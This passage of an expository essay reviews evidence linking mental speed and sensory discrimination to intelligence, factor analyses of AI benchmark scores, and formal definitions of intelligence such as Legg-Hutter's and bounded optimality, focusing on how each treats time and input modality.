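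A sample of 24 children was far too small to support that conclusion. If the senses had correlated with one another at 0.40 instead of 0.25, the same formula would have given 0.81. In another of Spearman's groups, the raw correlation between discrimination and intelligence was −0.25, and it became positive only after he adjusted for age. In a third group, the correlations with intelligence were 0.13 for sight and 0.12 for touch, which he attributed to poor sensory tests.

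His other finding has lasted much better. At a preparatory school, marks in classics, French, English and mathematics all correlated positively with each other, and with pitch discrimination and musical talent. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests, and call it the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by proposing that a single common function contributes to every test, along with something specific to each. The statistical version of that common function is the general factor, or *g*.

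### How a factor comes out of correlations

Suppose that a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, mental arithmetic and block puzzles, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.49. One factor can reproduce this pattern if each person's score is

score = 0.7 × g + a part specific to the test.

The 0.7 is the test's loading, or its correlation with the factor. Two tests share only g, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, here also 49%. The other 51% comes from specific skills and luck.

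Three tests are too few to check the theory, because one can nearly always find three loadings that match three positive correlations. Four tests allow a check, because they can be divided into two pairs in three ways. If a single factor is at work, multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same number for each division. Spearman's figures for classics, French, English and mathematics give close but not identical products: 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52 and 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47.

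A single factor fits larger test batteries less well, because some tests correlate with each other more strongly than g can explain. Psychologists usually classify these clusters of related tests with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. *Age and Sex Invariance of the Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Cognitive Abilities* describes the model's three levels as more than 70 narrow abilities, about ten broad ones, and g at the top. A 2025 proposal for scoring AI systems takes its list of components from the same model. Four of the broad abilities are most relevant to speed and the senses.

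| Broad ability | A typical test |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Find the rule in a grid of shapes and complete it |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Decide which of several drawings shows the same object turned round |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Cross out every letter *e* on a page against the clock |
| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Press the button that matches the signal as soon as it appears |

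In the model, reasoning, visual ability and speed are thus separate abilities that people can have in different amounts, though all are positively correlated. The division between the two kinds of speed is less well established. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* argues that they differ only because psychologists test one on paper and the other on a computer.

John Horn and John Carroll never agreed about g, the top level of the model that bears their names. McGrew (2023), whom both men informally mentored, recalls in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that Horn considered g a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological that affects the speed and efficiency of thought, but he conceded that it could be a mathematical artefact. McGrew reports that both were unhappy when people took the joint name as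 a sign that they agreed.

### Three explanations for the same numbers

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the standard reasoning in the field, which is that some underlying attribute must affect all the scores because they correlate positively. That attribute might be fast nerves, in which case general intelligence could consist of speed.

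A second explanation is that different tests use overlapping sets of processes. For example, each of the three tests above could depend equally on 100 processes, with a person's strength in one process unrelated to their strength in any other. Each pair of tests could share 49 processes that the third does not use, leaving each test two of its own. Any two tests would then correlate at 49/100 = 0.49. Factor analysis would give the same result as before, with loadings of 0.7, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

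Kovacs and Conway (2019) defend a modern version called process overlap theory. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* states its central claim, that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. Executive processes, which keep attention on the task and hold information in mind, recur most often. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a weakness in one of these processes acts as a bottleneck that strength elsewhere can't make up for. This would help explain why, as Kovacs and Conway note, mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability. Poor attention lowers every score, but when people's attention is good enough, their scores depend more on specific talents.

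The third explanation, mutualism, comes from a 2006 paper by the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues. Abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary gets more out of an arithmetic lesson, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. In the model, each ability grows until it reaches the level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (sum of the other abilities),

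where Kᵢ is the limit it would have reached alone and M is the strength of the help. Take three abilities whose limits are completely independent, and let M be 0.2. A little algebra shows that the final levels correlate at 0.5. The factor is almost the same as in the other two cases, and again no single cause lies behind it.

Some direct evidence supports mutualism. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported in 2017 that among 785 people aged 14 to 25, those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, and vice versa.

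The three explanations have different implications for a slow reasoner. If speed is the common cause, it should be poor at everything. If tests draw on overlapping processes, speed may be one ingredient among many, and a reasoner might lack it and still have the rest. Under mutualism, quick perception could help reasoning develop and then become unnecessary, much as Beethoven learned music by hearing it but could still compose after going deaf. We can't tell from a table of correlations which explanation is right, so psychologists have studied speed more directly.

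### Reaction times

Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist, began a long series of such studies in the 1970s. People rested a finger on a home button and moved it to whichever of several lights came on. The task is so easy that almost everyone gets it right, so people differ only in how long they take. *Binet’s Error* explains the reasoning by comparing people to computers: if everyone runs the same program, those with faster processors will finish sooner, and that speed should help with everything else they think about.

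Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found a consistent link between processing speed and intelligence, which tends to strengthen as the speed task gets more complex. Schubert (2015) reports that the average correlation in their review was −0.24, so speed accounted for about 6% of the variance in intelligence scores.

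Most of those studies used volunteers who were easy to recruit. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) used a better sample of 2,196 people aged about 30, 50 and 69, who broadly represented the population around Glasgow. In the simple test, participants pressed a button whenever a zero appeared. In the four-choice test, they pressed the button matching whichever of four digits appeared.

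| Age | Simple reaction time and intelligence | Four-choice reaction time and intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.27 | −0.44 |
| 50 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 69 | −0.32 | −0.53 |

The middle figure for the four-choice test, −0.47, means that reaction time accounts for 22% (0.47²) of the variance in intelligence scores among 50-year-olds. That is a lot for a button-pressing task, but it leaves 78% unexplained. Many people who react quickly do badly on the intelligence test, and vice versa.

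The 22% probably overstates the link with reasoning, because the intelligence test rewarded speed. It had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, so a quick person could reach more of them. For simple reactions, the relation was also steeper among people with low scores, which suggests that being very slow is a handicap but being very fast adds little.

One early theory made a more precise prediction. Reaction time rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of options doubles:

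reaction time = a + b × log₂(number of options).

If intelligence is the speed at which a person handles information, it should depend on the slope b, the time added by each doubling of the number of choices, and not on the starting point a, which reflects simple reactions. But Der and Deary report that in later work, average simple and choice reaction times both predicted test scores better than the slope did.

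### Inspection time and the diffusion model

Reaction times depend on movement and caution as well as perception. Inspection time tests let participants answer without hurrying. A shape with two vertical lines, one longer than the other, appears for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers it, and the participant then says which line was longer. The score is the shortest exposure at which the answers are still reliable.

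The inspection time test is as close as psychologists have come to a test of fast perception alone, and it correlates with intelligence at least as well as reaction time does. *SPEED OF INFORMATION PROCESSING* (2011) cites reviews from the 1980s that put the correlation at about −0.5, or 25% of the variance, after corrections of the kind Spearman invented. A 2001 meta-analysis by Jennifer Grudnik and John Kranzler, covering more than 4,000 people, gave −0.51 after correction and −0.30 before it. The uncorrected number is closer to what a researcher would see in practice. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, a typical study, found a correlation of −0.34.

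The same study gives a reason to doubt that people have one mental speed. Participants who could rotate an object in their mind quickly also did better on the reasoning test, but their rotation speed was not clearly related to their inspection time. The sample was too small to rule out a weak relationship.

Another way to take reaction times apart is mathematical. The diffusion model describes a choice between two answers as a tug-of-war, in which noisy evidence pushes a running total towards one boundary or the other. In each brief interval Δt the total changes by

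v × Δt + noise,

and the person responds when it reaches a boundary. The drift rate, v, is the average pull towards the correct answer. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, and a separate quantity, non-decision time, covers taking in the stimulus and moving the hand. Two people with the same reaction time can therefore have very different profiles. One may gather evidence slowly but settle for little of it, while the other gathers it fast and waits for more.

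Drift rate is the diffusion model parameter that correlates most consistently with intelligence. People with a high drift rate on one task tend to have a high one on others. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* reports that a factor based on drift rates from five tasks correlated with every other ability factor in the battery. Researchers have usually called drift rate "speed of processing", but Weigard, Molloy and colleagues (2026) argue that this name is wrong in *The diffusion model’s drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed*.

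Their alternative model has a separate counter for each answer, and the person gives the answer whose counter reaches its threshold first. Suppose Ann's counters collect 5 units of evidence a second for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, while Bob's collect 4 and 1. Ann gathers more evidence overall, so she is faster. But the gap between the counters is 2 for Ann and 3 for Bob, so Bob is better at picking out what matters. Weigard and colleagues fitted both models to data from about 1,000 adults and 9,000 children who matched pictures, and from 226 adults who judged numbers of asterisks. They conclude that drift rate mainly measures Bob's kind of advantage. If so, some of the best evidence that intelligent people are "fast" is evidence that they are good at ignoring what is irrelevant, even in a task that takes half a second.

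### Which part of the brain's response matters

Electrodes on the scalp can time the stages between seeing something and responding to it. In *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017) used this method on 122 people doing reaction-time tasks in two sessions. The speed of the later stages accounted for about 80% of the variance in general intelligence, which would correspond to a correlation of around 0.9.

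This is by far the highest figure in the literature. It describes a relation between statistical factors from which the model has removed measurement error, not between raw scores. The sample of 122 people is also small for a model of this kind, and a larger sample would probably give a lower figure.

The speed that goes with intelligence seems to come mostly after basic perception. Schubert and colleagues did not find that more intelligent participants were quicker at every stage, as they should be if fast nerves made people intelligent. They suggest that in more intelligent people, information passes more efficiently from attention and working memory, at the front of the brain, to memory storage further back. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed* also points to two later waves, the N2 and the P3, which typically arrive more than a fifth of a second after the stimulus. By then,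 Thorpe's participants had begun to distinguish pictures with animals from pictures without.

More intelligent people aren't always faster. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* analysed results from 1,176 adults who took simple speed tests and a test of pattern puzzles. Those with higher general intelligence were quicker on the simple tests but took longer to reach correct answers on the difficult puzzles. They seem to take more time when it is useful.

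### Sensory discrimination after Spearman

Galton's idea has regained some support since its early failure. *Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* describes a century of positive correlations between intelligence and tests of hearing, sight and touch, usually a modest 0.2 to 0.4 or so for a single test. In 2004, Ian Deary and colleagues revisited Spearman's stronger claim that general discrimination and general intelligence correlate perfectly. They estimated the correlation at 0.68 in a sample of 899 people, which is substantial but well below Spearman's result.

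In 2013 Michael Melnick and colleagues at the University of Rochester published a much more striking result for vision. Participants watched stripes drift left or right, and the researchers measured how long the stripes had to stay on the screen for people to identify the direction correctly. Most people need more time when the moving pattern is large, probably because the visual system suppresses broad background motion so that small moving objects stand out. People with high IQs were quicker than others with the small pattern, but the large one slowed them down more. The strength of this suppression correlated with IQ at 0.64 in a pilot study of 12 people and at 0.71 in a second study of 53.

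Sandra Arranz-Paraíso and Ignacio Serrano-Pedraza repeated the motion test with 50 people in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.43. With so few participants, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. They also tried a test of visual suppression based on contrast instead of motion, and found a correlation of −0.09, whereas an earlier study of that test had reported 0.87. The motion effect may be real, but it is probably smaller than the original paper suggested, and it doesn't seem to extend to visual suppression in general.

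Even a solid correlation between intelligence and a sensory test does not establish what the test measures. *Visual orientation discrimination skills are tightly linked with specific aspects* found that people who could detect smaller differences in the tilt of striped patches did better on four intelligence subtests. But the patches appeared one after the other, so participants had to remember the first while they looked at the second. Memory and steady attention could explain the link, with sharp eyesight contributing little. This explanation is less convincing for the motion experiment, because someone who merely had better attention should have done better with the large pattern too.

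### Does speeding people up make them reason better?

A correlation between speed and intelligence doesn't show that speed causes intelligence. One way to test for causation is to make people faster and see whether their reasoning improves. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this with nicotine patches in *Faster, but not smarter*. In a double-blind experiment, 47 participants received nicotine in one session and a placebo in another. Nicotine shortened their reaction times on a memory task and made the P3 wave arrive sooner, but their intelligence scores didn't change significantly.

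Schubert and colleagues conclude that the result contradicts theories in which speed causes intelligence, and they propose that some structural property of the brain produces both. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. The conference version, *Faster equals smarter?*, reports a p-value of 0.078 for the effect on intelligence, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the estimated effect was not much smaller than the one on reaction times. If nicotine sped people up by a fifth of a standard deviation, and a 0.47 correlation was due entirely to speed, scores should rise by 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.09 standard deviations. That is 1.4 IQ points, too small a gain to detect reliably in 47 people.

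An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, participants scored higher on a difficult test of pattern puzzles after smoking than without it. But people know whether they have just smoked, and regular smokers may think less clearly when they go without. Nicotine patches allowed a better design, and on balance these experiments are weak evidence against a large causal effect of speed.

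As people get older, they slow down and do worse on tests of fluid reasoning. In an influential 1996 theory, the psychologist Timothy Salthouse argued that the slowing causes much of the decline in reasoning. Someone who works through the early steps of a problem too slowly may run out of time for the later ones, or may forget the early results before they need them.

In Der and Deary's data, average four-choice reaction times were 539 milliseconds at age 30, 623 at 50 and 729 at 69, while average intelligence test scores fell from 39 to 36 to 28. Two things that both change with age will correlate across age groups whether or not one causes the other. When Der and Deary pooled the three groups, the correlation between reaction time and test score was −0.58, stronger than in any group separately.

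Studies using the diffusion model have since undermined the idea of a general slowing. In 2022 Mischa von Krause and colleagues applied the model to data from nearly 1.2 million people who had sorted words and pictures into categories online. Average reaction times began to rise in early adulthood, but drift rate stayed high until about 60. Before that age people responded more slowly because they grew more cautious and took longer over stages outside the decision, such as moving a finger. *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, a smaller study with a wider range of tasks, also found that caution and non-decision time rose with age. Drift rate fell in some of its tasks but showed no overall trend. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* describes similarly mixed results across the literature.

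Reasoning scores in most studies begin to fall well before 60, so a loss of drift rate can't be the main reason for the early decline, though it could still matter in old age. The causes of one person's decline may also not explain why two people of the same age differ in reasoning. *Binet's Error* argues that the decline and the differences between people have different causes.

### Explaining differences and explaining flight

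Suppose engineers who have never seen an aircraft want to build one. They catch a thousand pigeons and measure how fast each one flies, how tightly it turns and how steeply it climbs. The scores all correlate, so the engineers extract a general flying factor and find that pigeons with a faster wingbeat score higher on it. This tells them something about why some pigeons fly better than others, but very little about how pigeons stay up. All the pigeons have wings of much the same shape, so wing shape explains almost none of the differences in their scores, and a statistical analysis would rank it near the bottom even though it matters most for flight.

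Intelligence research has the same limitation, because the general factor summarises how people differ and does little to explain what they all have in common that lets them learn chess, law and plumbing. Nearly everyone in these studies could see, and all had grown up surrounded by objects and other people. Perception could be indispensable to human reasoning and still be almost uncorrelated with reasoning scores, because everyone tested had enough of it. A strong correlation wouldn't prove that perception is indispensable either, since good nutrition or a healthy brain could improve both.

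The range of speeds is also very narrow. Most of Der and Deary's participants took between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds to make a four-way choice, so we can't extrapolate from their results to a system that takes 12 seconds over a move. These studies support the more limited conclusion that people's speed on simple tasks and skill in reasoning are moderately correlated, with many exceptions, and that the causal connection is weak or unproven.

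### General factors in AI models

Researchers have begun to apply the same statistics to AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. In 2023, David Ilić examined 1,232 language models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance in their scores. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac matched 12 tests to CHC abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They again found a positive manifold and a general factor, this time among 591 models. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor.

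The number of factors depends on the models and tasks analysed. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In a 2025 analysis of newer models, Greg Burnham of the research institute Epoch AI found one dominant dimension and a second that separated models good at working as agents from those good at vision. The second dimension hints that visual ability may be less closely tied to other abilities in AI models than in people.

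An AI general factor is even harder to interpret than a human one. Many models on a public leaderboard are slightly altered copies of the same few originals, so 1,232 models are not comparable to 1,232 independent people. Training spending is a fairly obvious common cause, since companies that spend more tend to get models that are better at almost everything. Burnham raises another possibility, that developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once.

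These four analyses measured the quality of answers but not latency, so they can't show whether capable models are also quick. People who score well on intelligence tests tend to be slightly faster than average, but there is reason to expect the opposite pattern in models. On the same hardware, a larger model usually needs more time for each token, and a reasoning model improves its answers by writing more tokens. A factor analysis that included response time might well find that the models with the highest scores were among the slowest.

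## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and how they treat time

A factor analysis can rank the people or models in a sample, but we can't use it to decide what would count as intelligence in a system unlike any of them. Computer scientists have therefore tried to define intelligence for any agent, whether a person, an ape or a program. Their definitions differ most in whether they penalise an agent for thinking longer or allow it unlimited time. They also differ, though less, in whether it matters if the agent receives information as pictures, sounds or text.

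### Universal intelligence

The best-known formula comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and settled on this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned each part into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

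Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent π, which can be any rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ uses the same history to produce an observation and a numerical reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment with capped rewards that a computer could in principle simulate.

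There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Each gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so the simplest environments count the most.

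These weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but that answer would earn no marks.

An agent needs to do well in many environments to score high on universal intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only remembers which actions have paid off. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised earlier, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

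### Why the environment waits

In this framework the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment does not change while the agent thinks. Legg and Hutter say that turn-taking is not a serious restriction, but it means their formula counts turns rather than seconds. An agent that thinks for a year before each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in milliseconds.

Slow learning does reduce the reward an agent earns early on. In one of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter, and each environment determines that by how it distributes its limited reward over time.

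Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition because they consider limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of one. If such limits are an unavoidable fact of physics, every real agent faces them anyway. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human, and argue that we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

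The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but a weaker one for ignoring time, because we naturally picture the rat solving problems at a human pace. We might well judge it differently if it needed a year for each problem. The argument that including time is unnecessary is also incomplete, because physical limits lower a slow agent's score only if the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. If every environment pauses until the agent acts, slowness doesn't lower its score, so leaving time out of the definition does affect the ranking.

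The form of the input matters much less. Observations are symbols from a finite set, which could stand for pixels, sounds or letters, so the agent needs some input but no particular sense. The form does have a small indirect effect, because a program that shows a chessboard as a picture has to include instructions for drawing the pieces. This makes it longer than a program that sends the moves as text, so it gets less weight. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very highly, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

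### A ranking that depends on the clock

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A slow reasoner always finds the best action if it has enough time. A fast reactive agent responds immediately from habit, which works fairly well in the first two environments and badly in the third.

| Environment | Weight | Reasoner, all paused | Reasoner, A and B live | Reactive agent, either way |
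|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The reasoner scores twice as much as the reactive agent when every environment waits. When A and B run live, its actions there always arrive too late and earn no reward, so it scores half as much as the reactive agent, though neither agent has changed. The reasoner's total is 1 minus the combined weight of the live environments, so it stays ahead only if that weight is less than 1/2. If A alone ran live, the two agents would tie.

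Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that the framework can represent a live clock. The environment could send an observation at every tick, and an agent that was still thinking would send a "no action" symbol. But someone would have to choose how long a tick lasts. It could be a nanosecond or a thousand years, and a choice of a few seconds would simply suit humans.

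AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, is an extreme case. Orseau and Ring (2012) observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real agent built to its specification would compute forever and never act. Such an agent would therefore achieve nothing in real time.

### Who chooses the weights?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. A fixed program can translate between any two reference machines, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But changing K by a single bit doubles or halves a weight. Suppose another machine gives C a weight of 1/2 and A and B 1/4 each. With A and B still live, the reasoner scores 0.5 and the reactive agent scores 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the ranking reverses again.

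Legg and Hutter suggest using a very simple reference machine, and expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the problem is serious, because an unfavourable reference machine can make the measure rank agents almost arbitrarily. It is therefore reasonable to hope that the choice between natural machines matters little, but this is not guaranteed.

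Another objection concerns the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them. Legg and Hutter can answer that we already treat a preference for simple patterns as a sign of intelligence, as when someone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. That supports giving simple environments more weight, but not the exact rule that each additional bit of complexity should halve an environment's weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight, so a genius who was careless with trivial tasks would score badly.

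The measure is also hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn it into a practical test by running agents in a random sample of computer-generated environments. Any such sample requires a reference machine, so a practical test still has the problem of choosing one.

### A test with a time limit

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe question whether a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They argue that ignoring time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because an exhaustive search would count as intelligent. They also note that some systems produce a passable answer quickly and improve it if they have more time. These seem more adaptable than systems that produce nothing useful for a long time.

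Their "anytime test" is meant for agents of any ability and any speed, and an examiner can stop it at any moment. It works as follows:

1. Start with a time slot of one microsecond and a complexity level of 1.
2. Choose an environment of about that complexity that the agent hasn't met. Let the agent interact with it until the slot ends, and record its average reward r, between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + r/2, so that success leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones. Multiply the time slot by 1.5.
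4. Repeat until the test ends. The score is the average of all the recorded rewards.

The test uses only environments where acting at random earns 0 on average and where the agent's choices can always affect its rewards. Otherwise, luck or a dead end could decide the score.

With these settings, the slot first exceeds one second in the 36th environment, so an agent that needs one second per action scores 0 in the first 35. An agent that needs ten seconds scores 0 in the first 40. A one-hour test covers about 52 environments. If both agents scored 0.8 in each of their remaining environments, they would finish with about 0.26 and 0.18, so the slower agent would score almost a third less. The gap narrows slowly as the test gets longer.

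A time limit also lets an agent cheat by taking one random action and stopping if it gets lucky. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe count fewer of an agent's actions the longer it has been idle. If it takes actions only in the first half of the time allowed, ten in total, only the first five count.

The environment waits for each action, but the wait uses up the time slot, just as a chess clock runs while the pieces stay still. Agents therefore lose points for being slow, but they never act on an outdated view of the environment.

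Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version that uses a number of turns instead of microseconds, so speed does not count and a slow agent only takes longer to test. The examiner can therefore decide whether speed is part of intelligence. Observations can likewise take any form that suits the agent. In one example, the agent sees a row of black and white cups and receives or loses a banana.

### The best program for a given machine

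Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already built time into a definition in 1995. They begin with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best available action at every instant. No real agent can do this in a complex environment, because working out the best action takes time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard that a real machine can meet, which they call bounded optimality:

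l_opt = the program l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, **E**).

M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs it can run, and **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average value of what happens when a program runs on M in those environments. Time passes in the environment while the program computes, so thinking reduces that value by whatever the agent loses by waiting.

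Russell and Subramanian distinguish what is computable from what is feasible. A behaviour is computable if some program would eventually produce the right output, but it is feasible only if a program can produce that output on time. A chess program could in principle always choose a perfect move by searching every line to the end of the game, but it would run out of time in every tournament game.

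One of their numerical examples has three ways of making a decision:

| Procedure | Time needed | Quality of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

If the agent knows that it has eight seconds, it should use procedure 3. If instead the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and a late decision is worth nothing, procedure 3 has a 30% chance of finishing in time and an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Procedure 2 has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25, so the agent should use procedure 2, even though it produces a worse decision.

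An agent that doesn't know what deadlines to expect can run a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the best answer so far. In Russell and Subramanian's example, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadlines if it runs on a machine four times as fast.

Bounded optimality allows any kind of input, but the input's form can affect the agent's score. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and has to direct each letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. Deciphering handwriting takes longer than reading a typed code, and the machine has to finish this perceptual work before the deadline.

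Bounded optimality is always relative to a machine and a set of environments. A mail sorter can be bounded optimal without being general, and a model that takes 12 seconds over each move could run the best program for its hardware and still lose every live game. To compare the intelligence of different systems, we have to compare their values of V across a wide range of environments, which again requires choosing the weights.

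### Agents that their environment computes

Bounded optimality still treats the agent's machine as separate from the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they sit outside their environment and affect it only through fixed channels. Real agents are smaller than their surroundings and made of the same material. Orseau and Ring therefore propose a definition in which the environment itself computes the agent:

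V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t × u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)].

Here π_t is the agent's complete state at step t, including its program and memory, and π_<t is the sequence of its earlier states. The environment's laws, ρ, give the probability of each possible next state, and the sum covers all of these states. The utility u measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how good the history is up to step t, and γ_t is the weight of that step. The most intelligent agent is the starting program with the highest V among those up to a set length.

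The equation has no term for thinking time and does not need one, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets and keeps changing while the agent thinks.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small patch of cells and earns utility for as long as one pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may destroy the heart. An agent that works out a perfect defence only after a glider has destroyed its heart does no better than one that never looked for a defence.

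There is no separate sensory input either. The glider changes some cells, and we can choose whether to call this perception by the agent. Of these definitions, this one makes it hardest to separate reasoning from the agent's physical surroundings.

It is also the hardest to apply. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that the framework offers no way to work out ρ, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, which in our case is the universe. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a different problem. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that an agent that modifies itself and treats its future versions as part of the environment may reason its way into postponing an important task forever.

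Later work has proved more limited results. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) shows that the capacity of an agent simulated inside its environment can't exceed the size of its internal state. This limits how much an embedded agent can remember and compute, but it doesn't specify how quickly the agent must respond.

### Computation and scarcity

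A definition can also account directly for the resources an agent uses. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, modifies universal intelligence in two ways in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). His "pragmatic general intelligence" weights goals and environments by a chosen probability distribution, so the measure can reflect the situations an agent is likely to face. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also adjusts the score for how much computing the agent uses.

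Goertzel's efficient measure adjusts for the amount of computation an agent uses, not for how long the agent takes. A thousand processors running for one second do as much work as one processor running for a thousand seconds, so the measure would penalize both about equally, even though only the first might catch a falling glass. The objection about the rat also applies, since an agent could outrank a more able one just by using less computation. Because Goertzel defines the measure with and without the adjustment, we can at least examine ability and efficiency separately.

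Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He thinks a good definition should be close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. His chapter *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that every real system has finite hardware and processes information at a finite speed. Wang usually divides "insufficient knowledge and resources" into three requirements. The system must be finite, be open to experience of any content, and work in real time, since a new task may arrive at any moment with its own time limit.

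On this view, a program that solves a problem by a fixed procedure, with all the memory and time it needs, isn't showing intelligence even if its answer is perfect. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, accepts much of this but suggests giving somewhat more weight to success at tasks. That would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts, whom we often judge by what they achieve.

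Wang's definition does not necessarily exclude a mathematician, human or artificial, who works with no deadline, because resources can be insufficient even without time pressure. The number of possible proofs grows so quickly with their length that nobody could check them all, so a mathematician must choose which ideas to pursue. The definition more clearly excludes a system that could never respond to a deadline. It does not require any particular sense, such as sight.

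### Learning from little experience

François Chollet's definition is about learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system already knows or has built in before it starts on a task, and experience is what it gets to practise on. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from that practice. Leaving out some weights, his measure is roughly

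intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

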